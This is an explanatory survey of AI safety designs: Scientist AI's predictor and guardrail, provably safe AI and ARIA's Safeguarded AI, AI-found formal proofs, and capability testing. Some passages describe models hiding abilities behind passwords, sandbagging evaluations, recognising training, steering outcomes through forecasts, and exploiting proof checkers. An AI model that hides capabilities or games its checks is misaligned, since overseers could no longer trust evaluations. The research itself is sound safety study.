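Bengio and colleagues state what the marking step must achieve but give no algorithm for it. A developer would have to write software that can tell, for example, whether a hospital's table of results is a measurement or the hospital's claim about one. Treating doubtful cases as claims keeps false statements from being marked as facts, but leaves few confirmed facts outside mathematics and science. The predictor would therefore have to learn what "X is true" means largely from statements whose truth it never sees confirmed. To help, the design requires training to treat the truth of each claim as a possible reason someone made it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers would still need to test whether the predictor learns the distinction.

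### Training towards the posterior

The next step is to train a neural network, Q, to estimate the probability of any statement y under conditions x. Its target is the Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where Dₙ is the dataset of n records and P₀ is the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. The prior favours theories with short descriptions, and each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability. The 2025 proposal uses this to argue that hidden agendas are unlikely to enter the theories. Ten extra bits of instructions for pursuing a goal would make a theory 1,024 times less probable in advance, and would probably not help it explain the data.

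The posterior also averages over theories. If two theories explain the evidence equally well, and one gives a 2% chance that a drug causes harm while the other gives 40%, the posterior gives 21%. A network trained in the ordinary way might learn only one of the theories, so it could output 2% with unjustified confidence.

Nobody can calculate this average over all possible theories, so Q approximates it. Training minimises a loss, J, which is zero only when Q matches the posterior on every question. A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that might help, such as "an engineer inspected the bridge this year". Q estimates their probabilities, and the system averages over the possibilities. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares the predictor to a network of theories that people can query. Training starts from random weights, because an existing language model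 would already have learned to imitate people.

### The scaffold and the guardrail

The predictor returns probabilities and keeps no memory between questions. Any searching, planning or tool use belongs in a scaffold, where people can inspect the rules for choosing actions.

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor as a guardrail. The designer specifies a harmful event H, and the guardrail compares its probability if the scaffold releases the answer with its probability if the scaffold withholds it:

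Δ = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Negative values count as zero. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the answer.

Suppose α is 0.5. If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 0.01% to 0.02%, Δ is about 0.69, so the scaffold withholds it. If the chance would rise from 10% to 12%, Δ is about 0.20, so the scaffold releases the answer even though the absolute increase is 200 times as large. A designer would therefore need a lower threshold where the background risk is high. The rule also assumes that withholding is the cautious choice, which may be wrong if a doctor needs an answer in an emergency.

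The scaffold also handles predictions that affect their own accuracy. If a bank's customers believe a forecast that it has a 90% chance of failing, they may withdraw their money and make that forecast correct. A forecast of 5% might be equally correct if it kept them calm. The scaffold must choose between such forecasts using explicit rules that people have checked, such as preferring the one that leads to less harm.

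### Consequence invariance

A training process has consequence invariance if it never rewards a predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. Developers may train the predictor to forecast those effects, but they may not favour one version over another because of them. The same rule covers the choice of which saved version to release, so a company would break it by choosing the version whose answers had pleased the most customers. Developers may add later observations to the dataset for a new training run, as ordinary records.

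Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition. Let σ be any rearrangement of future outcomes that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in future coin tosses. If ν gives the probability that training moves from one predictor to the next, then invariance requires

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

In words, training must treat a predictor and its rearranged counterpart alike.

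A simplified version of their example shows how a system could steer events through accurate forecasts, which a predictor with this kind of symmetry cannot do. A counter starts at zero on a number line and repeatedly moves one step left or right. The chance that it moves right equals whatever probability the system announces, provided this is between 25% and 75%. Every announcement in that range is correct, so accuracy alone doesn't determine what the system should announce. A system with the goal of getting the counter to +10 could announce 75% whenever the counter was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above, and its forecasts would be perfectly accurate.

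Left and right are mirror images here, so an invariant predictor must satisfy

Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

where z is the counter's position. If it announces 75% at +5, it must announce 25% at −5, which pushes the counter away from +10. It therefore cannot steer the counter to +10 from everywhere on the line. But it could steer it to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Invariance only prevents steering between outcomes that the prior treats symmetrically.

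The requirement also applies to the training process. The finished predictor can still make skewed errors. Bengio and colleagues think developers could build the formal property into the loss, but they acknowledge that outsiders would find it hard to verify by testing the system's behaviour.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

A perfectly trained predictor would match the posterior, but real training stops earlier. Theorem 5.26, the main safety theorem of the 2026 paper, concerns these imperfect predictors. In the theorem, a predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail for the whole deployment would raise the log-odds of H, compared with releasing nothing, by more than a chosen limit.

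The proof groups predictors into bands with nearly equal loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random, before training. Let C be a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. Then, at every training step,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

This follows because the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R, so the average over all the bands cannot be higher. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were instead a billion, the bound would be 1, which is useless. The safety argument therefore depends on whether C and R are small.

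The argument for a small R is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In one example, the predictor serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to many initially healthy users. To cause this, the predictor might have to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and they were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be

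0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, which matters because errors from a single network, like those from copies of one model, often have a common cause. A predictor that mistook a certain kind of manipulation for emotional support might approve all 10,000 replies. The paper's more detailed analysis allows for this, since its estimate weakens if harmful errors lie in directions where the network can vary widely with little change in loss. Bengio and colleagues don't measure how often this happens.

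C should be small because consequence-invariant training gives no reward for causing H. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident, for example if they shared some feature with accurate ones. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

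A simpler result in the paper's appendix doesn't need C. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, so using it with safeguards becomes as safe as using the posterior with the same safeguards. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That holds in the limit only if the posterior itself is safe to use. If the dataset contains too little information about a hazard, even a perfect approximation of the posterior could miss it.

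### Assumptions and exclusions

The argument depends on several assumptions that a developer would have to support for a particular system.

| Assumption | Support in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss before training | An argument about coordinated errors, with no measurements |
| Training doesn't greatly increase their share | The absence of any reward for causing harm |
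| Training is consequence-invariant | A design requirement that is hard to check from outside |
| The prior and dataset don't favour harmful outcomes | An assumption that excludes deliberate manipulation |
| The exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail throughout deployment | Something to check or assume for each harm and each deployment |

The last assumption is needed because the guardrail examines one answer at a time. With a threshold of 0.1, it could release 50 answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.099. If the increases added up, they would total 4.95 and multiply the odds of harm by about 141. A series of acceptable answers could be unacceptable as a whole, as with separately approved modules. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers, but leave the details to future work.

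The designer must also define H. They consider this a very difficult question about values and don't try to settle it.

The safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, malicious questions, prompt injection, or unintended, uncoordinated errors caused by too little data or computation. It also doesn't cover larger agentic systems that use the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. The marking step might help with prompt injection, because an instruction hidden in a document would enter the system as something a person wrote, not as a command.

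Another gap is that the network may contain information that is missing from its output. The Explainer has to put its reasoning into statements that people can read, which may reveal some of this information, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some could remain hidden.

### Propensity without a limit on capability

Most of this argument concerns propensity. It gives reasons to expect that the predictor won't mislead people in a coordinated way, but it establishes no upper limit on what the predictor knows or what a determined user could do with it. LawZero describes the aim as understanding "of arbitrary depth and scope".

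In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues expect computation to be the only limit on training the part that answers questions, because the system can generate its own practice questions once it has good theories. They compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page of code although strong play takes a large network and a lot of practice. A developer therefore cannot assume that keeping the dataset fixed will stop the system from becoming more capable.

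The 2026 paper also argues that a good predictor would keep enough information to reproduce an ordinary language model's next-token probabilities. Even if training started from random weights, someone with full access could, in principle, recover a text generator that imitates people, including their plans and deceptions.

Restricting the output to probabilities gives little protection against misuse. A user could ask whether each of several approaches would work and follow the most promising one. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one of about a million options (2^20). The 2025 proposal warns that a user could design a biological weapon by asking such questions, or turn the predictor into an agent by having a scaffold repeatedly ask it what an agent would do next. Its proposed defence is a guardrail at least as capable as the system it guards, so weakening the predictor to limit misuse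 could also weaken the guardrail.

Developers can't forecast performance from the design either. Each consistent question has one correct probability under the posterior, but nobody can compute it for most questions of interest. The accuracy results hold given enough data and computation, but they don't specify how much is enough, so a developer can't use them to work out how well a network of a given size will predict a drug's side effects.

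To bound capabilities, a designer would have to add another restriction. The 2025 proposal suggests using a general Scientist AI to train specialist AIs, each limited to one field of science. The bound would then depend on how well the narrow training excluded everything else.

### Whether a predictor has to act in order to learn

According to an appendix in the 2026 paper, people or a scaffold can gather information for the predictor by running experiments and asking questions. This is its reply to the common objection that a useful system has to do these things itself. Any new documents go through the marking step before the predictor uses them. If a trained component chooses which tools to call, its training should reward better predictions, not effects on the world.

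The 2025 proposal describes how this could work in science. The system would rate each possible experiment by its expected information gain:

gain = uncertainty about the theories now − expected uncertainty after seeing the result

Suppose two theories are equally likely. If one predicts that a liquid will turn red in an experiment and the other that it will turn blue, running the experiment provides one bit of information and settles which theory is right. If both predict red, it provides none. The system would suggest informative experiments, a guardrail would reject dangerous ones, and people would carry out the rest.

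This shows that a predictor can benefit from experiments without receiving rewards for their real-world consequences, but it may not learn as quickly as a system that trains on its own actions. The same uncertainty affects Drexler's separation of planners from agents. The reply also moves agency into the scaffold, which the safety theorem doesn't cover. A scaffold that can order chemicals and operate laboratory equipment needs its own limits, such as restricted tool permissions.

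### Experiments so far

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed one experimental study, which tested existing language models rather than a Scientist AI predictor. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. One type of disturbance, dropout, is also a training technique, so the researchers discuss whether models could recognise when they are being trained. A model that recognised training might behave differently once it ended, but the study doesn't test whether Scientist AI would avoid this problem.

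LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero plans to use to train and evaluate the main components of Scientist AI at scale. The 2025 proposal also includes a short-term plan to fine-tune an existing language model as a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether the predictor itself distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X" and gives consistent answers when researchers paraphrase or translate a question.

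## Designs that come with a proof

Scientist AI's safety theorem limits the probability of harm, but the limit contains constants that nobody can compute. Other designers aim for guarantees that an outsider can check. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such designs, each with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
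- A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, using quantities in the world model.
- A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. It may check a proof or calculate an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The AI in such a design can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can establish that its outputs are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale of eleven levels, from no guarantee to a proof short enough for people to read. They count only the top three levels as strong, and ordinary testing falls well below these.

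### A heating plant with a temperature limit

Suppose a boiler heats water for a block of flats, and an AI controller sets the burner once a minute. The water must never exceed 90 °C. An engineer models the plant as

T′ = T + 4u − 0.05(T − 20) + w

where T is the temperature now, T′ is the temperature a minute later, and u is the burner's power, from 0 to 1. The term w covers whatever the engineer can't predict, such as tenants running hot taps, and lies between −0.5 and 0.5. At full power the water would settle at about 100 °C, so something has to enforce the limit.

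The specification is that T never exceeds 90. A few lines of ordinary code sit between the controller and the burner and turn the burner off whenever T is 88 or more. If the water is at or below 90 now, the verifier has two cases to check:

1. If T is below 88, the burner may run at full power, and T′ is less than 0.95 × 88 + 1 + 4 + 0.5 = 89.1.
2. If T is between 88 and 90, the burner is off, and T′ is at most 0.95 × 90 + 1 + 0.5 = 87.

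Either way, the water is still below 90 a minute later, so the same argument applies to the next minute and every one after that. The proof holds for any controller, however capable, that can affect the water only through the burner. It doesn't show that the flats will be warm, since a controller that never lit the burner would also keep the water below 90.

Even a correct proof guarantees how the real system behaves only if the model is right. If the thermometer reads two degrees low, the burner may keep running until the water is actually at 90 °C, and a minute later the water could reach 0.95 × 90 + 5.5 = 91 °C. If a gas valve sticks open, the water heats toward 100 °C whatever the code does.

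Engineers can include some of this doubt in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, Dalrymple and colleagues point out, the guarantee should hold for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

A year has 525,600 minutes. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for the year is only 59%, and raising it to 99.5% requires an ε of one in 100 million. The engineer has to estimate ε from experience with boilers, because the proof cannot supply it.

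Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions, and a backup controller that takes over when the two differ. The backup must bring the system to a safe state. Switching the system off may not be safe, for example when a self-driving car is on a motorway. A monitor would quickly detect the stuck valve but would probably miss the faulty thermometer, because a constant error of two degrees changes the expected next reading by only 0.1 degrees. The plant would need a second thermometer to detect that error.

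### From open agency to Safeguarded AI

David Dalrymple had outlined a much larger version of this scheme in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). People and AI systems would build a formal model of the world, people would state which outcomes they could accept, and a plan would go ahead only after it was verified against both. Dalrymple and colleagues credit Drexler's open agency model with similarly separating specifying a problem, solving it and checking the solution. Dalrymple wanted proofs instead of the competing AI reviewers that Drexler relied on.

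Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro extended the idea to hardware in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of their hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore proposed building larger systems from simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with its own proof and a way to reveal tampering. Their examples include AI chips that work only in one place or for a limited time, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens.

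The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up these ideas in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director. ARIA aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields behind a "gatekeeper" that would let an output through only with a mathematical guarantee. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only this way. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were working on the applications part of the programme in April 2025.

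The programme then changed direction twice. ARIA first cancelled the machine-learning part and moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and verification. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon acquire many of the abilities ARIA had planned to pay for. In May 2026, Nora Ammann added in the updated programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA turned mainly to cybersecurity and dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications such as energy networks, though existing projects continued. Dalrymple became an adviser.

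By early December 2026, ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, listed eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million, but no finished demonstration. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. In an earlier project, a team studying pharmaceutical supply chains had interviewed more than 80 professionals and modelled the processes mathematically, and was testing solutions with industrial partners. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its main aim is now to verify what AI systems produce, especially software, so the original gatekeeper would remain largely untested even if the programme fully succeeded.

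### Missing models and missing definitions

The heating plant is an easy case because its model fits on one line. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Dickson adds that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees about AI systems in the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this, noting that a perfect model of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

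To prove that a DNA synthesis machine never makes any sequence on a fixed list, an engineer needs a model of the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose rejecting every sequence that could be used to produce a pathogen. Proving that the machine does this would be much harder, because it would require a model of how molecules cause disease. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one biological proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

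Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but the system's own model could be as hard to inspect as the rest of its network, and a guarantee needs a model that people can trust.

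People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and understandable, so they suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the proof to cover all of it. This works for the tenants' taps, whose effect is at most half a degree. But the proof would fail for almost any useful chatbot, because a list of everything users might do with its answers includes the harm that the specification forbids.

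"Harm" also has no agreed formal definition. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances. A designer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. Measurable substitutes tend to fail when a system optimizes for them. If the heating controller also ran the radiators and had to keep the average temperature across the flats at 20 °C, it could meet the requirement by holding half the flats at 30 °C and the other half at 10 °C.

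### What became cheap

Checking a proof is mechanical, but until recently people had to find the proof themselves, which took a lot of work even when the model and specification were simple. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year, according to Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026).

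AI has greatly reduced the work of searching for proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The Russian news site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. The proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions took around 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

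*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release. Michael Rubinstein's computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), also confirmed both this proof and a later version of 76,000 lines. Reviewers of such a proof can let software check the steps and focus on whether the final statement is really the Riemann hypothesis and whether the checking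 software is sound.

The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one sentence: every zero of the zeta function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. It dates from 1859, so nobody had to decide what the proof should establish, or build a world model, since the zeta function is completely specified by its definition. The proof therefore shows that AI can find extremely long proofs, but it is not evidence that anyone can write a specification of harm or an accurate model of a city.

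Dalrymple and colleagues suggested training a specialised prover only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would know little about the outside world. General models have produced these proofs instead. A checker can be a few hundred lines of code, so its users have to trust only the checker, not the model that wrote the proof. But a capable model might exploit a flaw in the checker. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that people now consider this possibility when a new Lean proof appears, and that a separate tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate one.

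### What remained expensive

The library project avoided much of the work of writing specifications by converting existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to check for crashes. Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would crash the library. This guarantee is far stronger than any test, but a library that returned an empty result for every input would also satisfy it.

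A stronger specification requires someone to decide what the program should do. Ammann describes another project in which AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. A program that left every file at its full size would also meet that requirement. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the version of zlib in the Linux kernel follows its published standard. People had already done the hard part, deciding what the program should do, when they wrote that standard.

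Proofs about software also depend on a world model. Keles points out that the library proofs assume a description of the processor and of how Linux runs programs, and either description could be wrong. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved. Even seL4 and CompCert, a well-known verified compiler, turned out to have bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) likewise argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and modelling. They work for a company that sells verification, but the library proofs support their claim.

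AI can also help by drafting specifications or finding cases where two drafts disagree, but someone who knows the system's purpose still has to choose between the drafts. Someone also has to measure whether the boiler loses 5% of its excess heat each minute, because a proof cannot establish that.

### Tasks that suit the scheme now

The scheme works best when people already agree on a short specification and the system's surroundings are either designed or easy to measure.

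| Task | Specification | World model | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a program with a faster version | Same outputs as the original | How the processor behaves | Good |
| Filter network messages | A published standard and a list of permitted connections | How the processor and network behave | Good |
| Control a boiler or power converter | Limits on a few measured quantities | Known equations with tested error ranges | Good |
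| Plan medicine deliveries | Limits on cost and shortages | Partly known, and includes people's decisions | Partial |
| Give medical or general advice | No agreed formal definition of harm | Would have to include the user's body and circumstances | Poor |

Examples of the first kind already exist. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that Harmonic's AI agent Aristotle fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic with very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. For the second kind, Dalrymple proposed a verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems whose connections have moved from dedicated wires to the internet. Security policies enforced in code, such as CaMeL's, also suit the scheme because the designer writes both the rules and the software that applies them.

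Between 2012 and 2017, the American defence research agency DARPA funded verified flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter. Ammann reports that expert attackers could not break the software. Verified software can still fail in ways its specification doesn't cover.

A proof about a program doesn't limit the AI that wrote it. Claude, for example, can do as much after verifying a library as it could before. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. To limit the AI itself, a designer has to put the verifier between the AI and everything it can affect, just as the code sits between the controller and the burner. An assessor should ask for the proof, the specification, and a record of who tests each assumption and how often, in addition to the evidence needed for any restriction on tools.

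## Testing whether the forecast holds

A limit derived from a design can be wrong if the code contains a mistake or an assumption is false, so someone has to run the finished system and check. The forecast has to be written down before the test, since people can explain almost any result afterwards.

### A procedure for testing

A developer could test claims about the invoice clerk, with its list of 40 approved suppliers, in six steps:

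1. Write the forecast down before running the system. For the clerk, this could be the earlier forecast that it will record 85 to 92% of invoices correctly. State which results would count as a surprise.
2. Name tasks that should be impossible, such as paying an unlisted supplier. Include some just beyond the limit, such as filing a 21st request in one day.
3. Fix the elicitation effort: the prompts, attempts, tokens, tools, fine-tuning and hours of expert time. A forecast needs the effort of normal use, while a bound needs as much as a capable attacker could afford.
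4. Run the tests. Include similar tasks that the system should be able to do, because failure on those suggests that the test itself is broken.
5. Compare the results with the written figures, and report every departure from the plan.
6. Apply the rule for surprises from step 1.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has a checklist for the third step: researchers should set a baseline, run a pilot study and report the techniques that failed as well as those that worked.

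If a system succeeds even once at a supposedly impossible task, the developer should find the cause before relying on any other limit from the same design. Forecasts with ranges need a different rule, because a 90% range should miss one time in ten. Among ten independent forecasts, four or more misses would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so that many misses would suggest that the ranges are too narrow.

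*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) followed a similar procedure with GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. Before collecting data, Starace predicted that changing only the scaffold would shift at least one model's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and that stronger models would be less sensitive to the change. The first prediction held. The gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds was 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the easier tasks. On the harder tasks, it reached 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. The second prediction failed because Opus gained more from structured scaffolds on the harder tasks than the two smaller Claude models did. Starace also listed departures from the plan, including 348 of 6,255 runs that never finished.

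### What 300 failures establish

Suppose testers try 300 times to make the clerk pay an unlisted supplier and never succeed. If the attempts are independent, the same calculation that gave 2.3% for 128 failures gives a 95% upper limit on p, the chance of success per attempt:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A success rate of 1% is therefore still compatible with the tests, and over 10,000 uses it would produce about 100 fraudulent payments. The highest success rate compatible with n failures in a row is about 3/n, so testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row to lower that limit to 1 in 10,000.

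Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has shown. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial's investigators looked for them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that software tests may show no failures only because the program marking the results is faulty. If the clerk's testers checked only the scaffold's own log, they would miss any payment that bypassed the scaffold.

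The attempts may not be independent either. If the 300 attempts consist of 30 attacks tried ten times each, and each attack gives the same result every time, the testers have only 30 independent attempts and the limit is about 10%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independence can make reliability estimates extremely optimistic.

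### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

The 1% limit applies only to the kinds of attempt the testers made. This is a larger uncertainty, because a fraudster may discover another kind that works every time.

Researchers study this problem by hiding an ability in a model and trying to recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore the strong performance without the password.

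On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject often restored performance on others, even when each had its own password. Examples from a weaker model recovered less, and adding more of them didn't make up the difference.

When the researchers had no good demonstrations, they used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers. This often worked if the locked model was sometimes right. It worked less well on competition maths, because the locked model imitated a weak model that gave few correct answers to reward.

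These results are much more encouraging for abilities that people already have, since people can supply the demonstrations, than for abilities that exceed those of any human expert. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that abilities hidden by accident may be harder to bring out than the ones they planted, because they trained their models specifically to do the tasks well. In a small experiment, models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

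Later work has used stronger locks. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) includes a model with circuit breaking, which changes both its internal processing and its answers when the password is missing. Supplying the opening of a response recovered part of the hidden ability in the paper's locked models without any training.

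Developers can also use locked models to check their testers, by hiding an ability in a copy of a model and measuring how much of it the testers recover. If the testers miss an ability that is known to be there, their failure to find one in the real system is weak evidence that none exists.

Unlocking a model doesn't show what it could do with better tools or more time. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated these gains for the models of that period. Their measure was the compute-equivalent gain,

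C′/C

where C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the amount that would have produced the same performance without the improvement. Most of the techniques they surveyed, including tools, better prompts and scaffolds, had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters and access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts and maths. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation. Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and had little confidence in any single estimate. They suggested a safety buffer, in which protective measures start at a capability level somewhat below the one considered dangerous.

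Those models are now old, but large gains still occur. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models with a budget of 2.5 million tokens succeeded 80% of the time on cybersecurity tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that task length rose to about 14 hours.

How much a model's score improves with a larger inference budget depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual published budgets with much larger ones. The increase added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of advanced maths problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. It added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a medical test. A tester who reports a score at only one budget therefore can't tell whether the model or the budget limited it.

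A token cap makes the forecast easier to test, because testers can run the system at the cap and ignore larger budgets. Without a cap, they have to keep raising the budget until the score levels off, and even then a different scaffold might raise the score again. METR (2024) advises evaluators to distinguish easily fixed failures from real limitations, and to test whichever version of the agent performs best.

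### Inability arguments and evidence from the design

In a safety case, an inability argument combines these tests into a claim that the system cannot do something dangerous. Goemans and colleagues build one for cyberattacks in stages:

1. The developer lists ways that people could misuse the system, starting with the easiest. One is a non-expert using it to find flaws in the software that runs critical infrastructure.
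2. For each, the developer chooses proxy tasks, such as hacking exercises in which the system has to find a hidden string of characters.
3. Tests of people with different levels of skill determine what score would amount to meaningful help.
4. The developer shows that the system scores below this level, and that neither weak elicitation nor deliberate underperformance explains the result.

Any of these stages can fail. A company that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly, and a government attacker may have better training data than the testers. The argument may also stop holding over time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on the model's inability to cause serious harm, but says this is unlikely to last as models cross dangerous capability thresholds.

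A design restriction helps with the last problem if it holds whichever model is used. Testers would have to show again for every new model that the clerk is too weak to commit a large fraud. With the €10,000 cap, they only need to check that the scaffold still enforces it, so they can focus on the scaffold's code and on ways around the scaffold.

Evidence from the design can also reduce the number of tests. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, show how to combine the two. Suppose an engineer has confidence θ, before any testing, that the failure rate is at most ε. After n independent tests without a failure, the engineer's confidence that the rate is at most some larger value p is at least

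θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

This is the most pessimistic answer consistent with θ. It assumes the rate is exactly ε if the engineer is right, and only just above p otherwise.

By a standard calculation, self-driving cars must drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. If testers are 90% confident before testing that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, the cars need to drive only 69 million miles, but if testers are only 10% confident, the figure is 476 million.

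The same formula works for the clerk. Suppose testers want 95% confidence that at most 1% of attempts to pay an unlisted supplier succeed. Without evidence from the design, they need about 300 attempts, all of which fail. If a code review has made them 90% confident that the true rate is at most one in 10,000, they need 76. If it has made them only 10% confident, they need 517.

The saving depends entirely on whether the 90% is justified. That figure must come from evidence such as the code review, and a developer eager to finish testing may set it too high. Under this method, no amount of testing can support a limit below ε. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites findings that even small departures from independence can matter.

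### What behaviour alone cannot establish

Even a perfect record of a system's behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do in new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this for AI systems that choose whichever action they expect to work best. They assume that the AI correctly predicts the effects of its actions in its training environment, and that an observer can see all its choices and their results there.

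One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the training environment, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. Among these patients, A works for everyone and B works for half. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients taking a second drug, which gives all of them healthy blood pressure.

Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond to either treatment after this change. A could help anywhere from 40% of all patients (if it helps none of the 60%) to 100%, and B anywhere from 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so the AI might expect either treatment to be better, and we can't tell which from its past behaviour.

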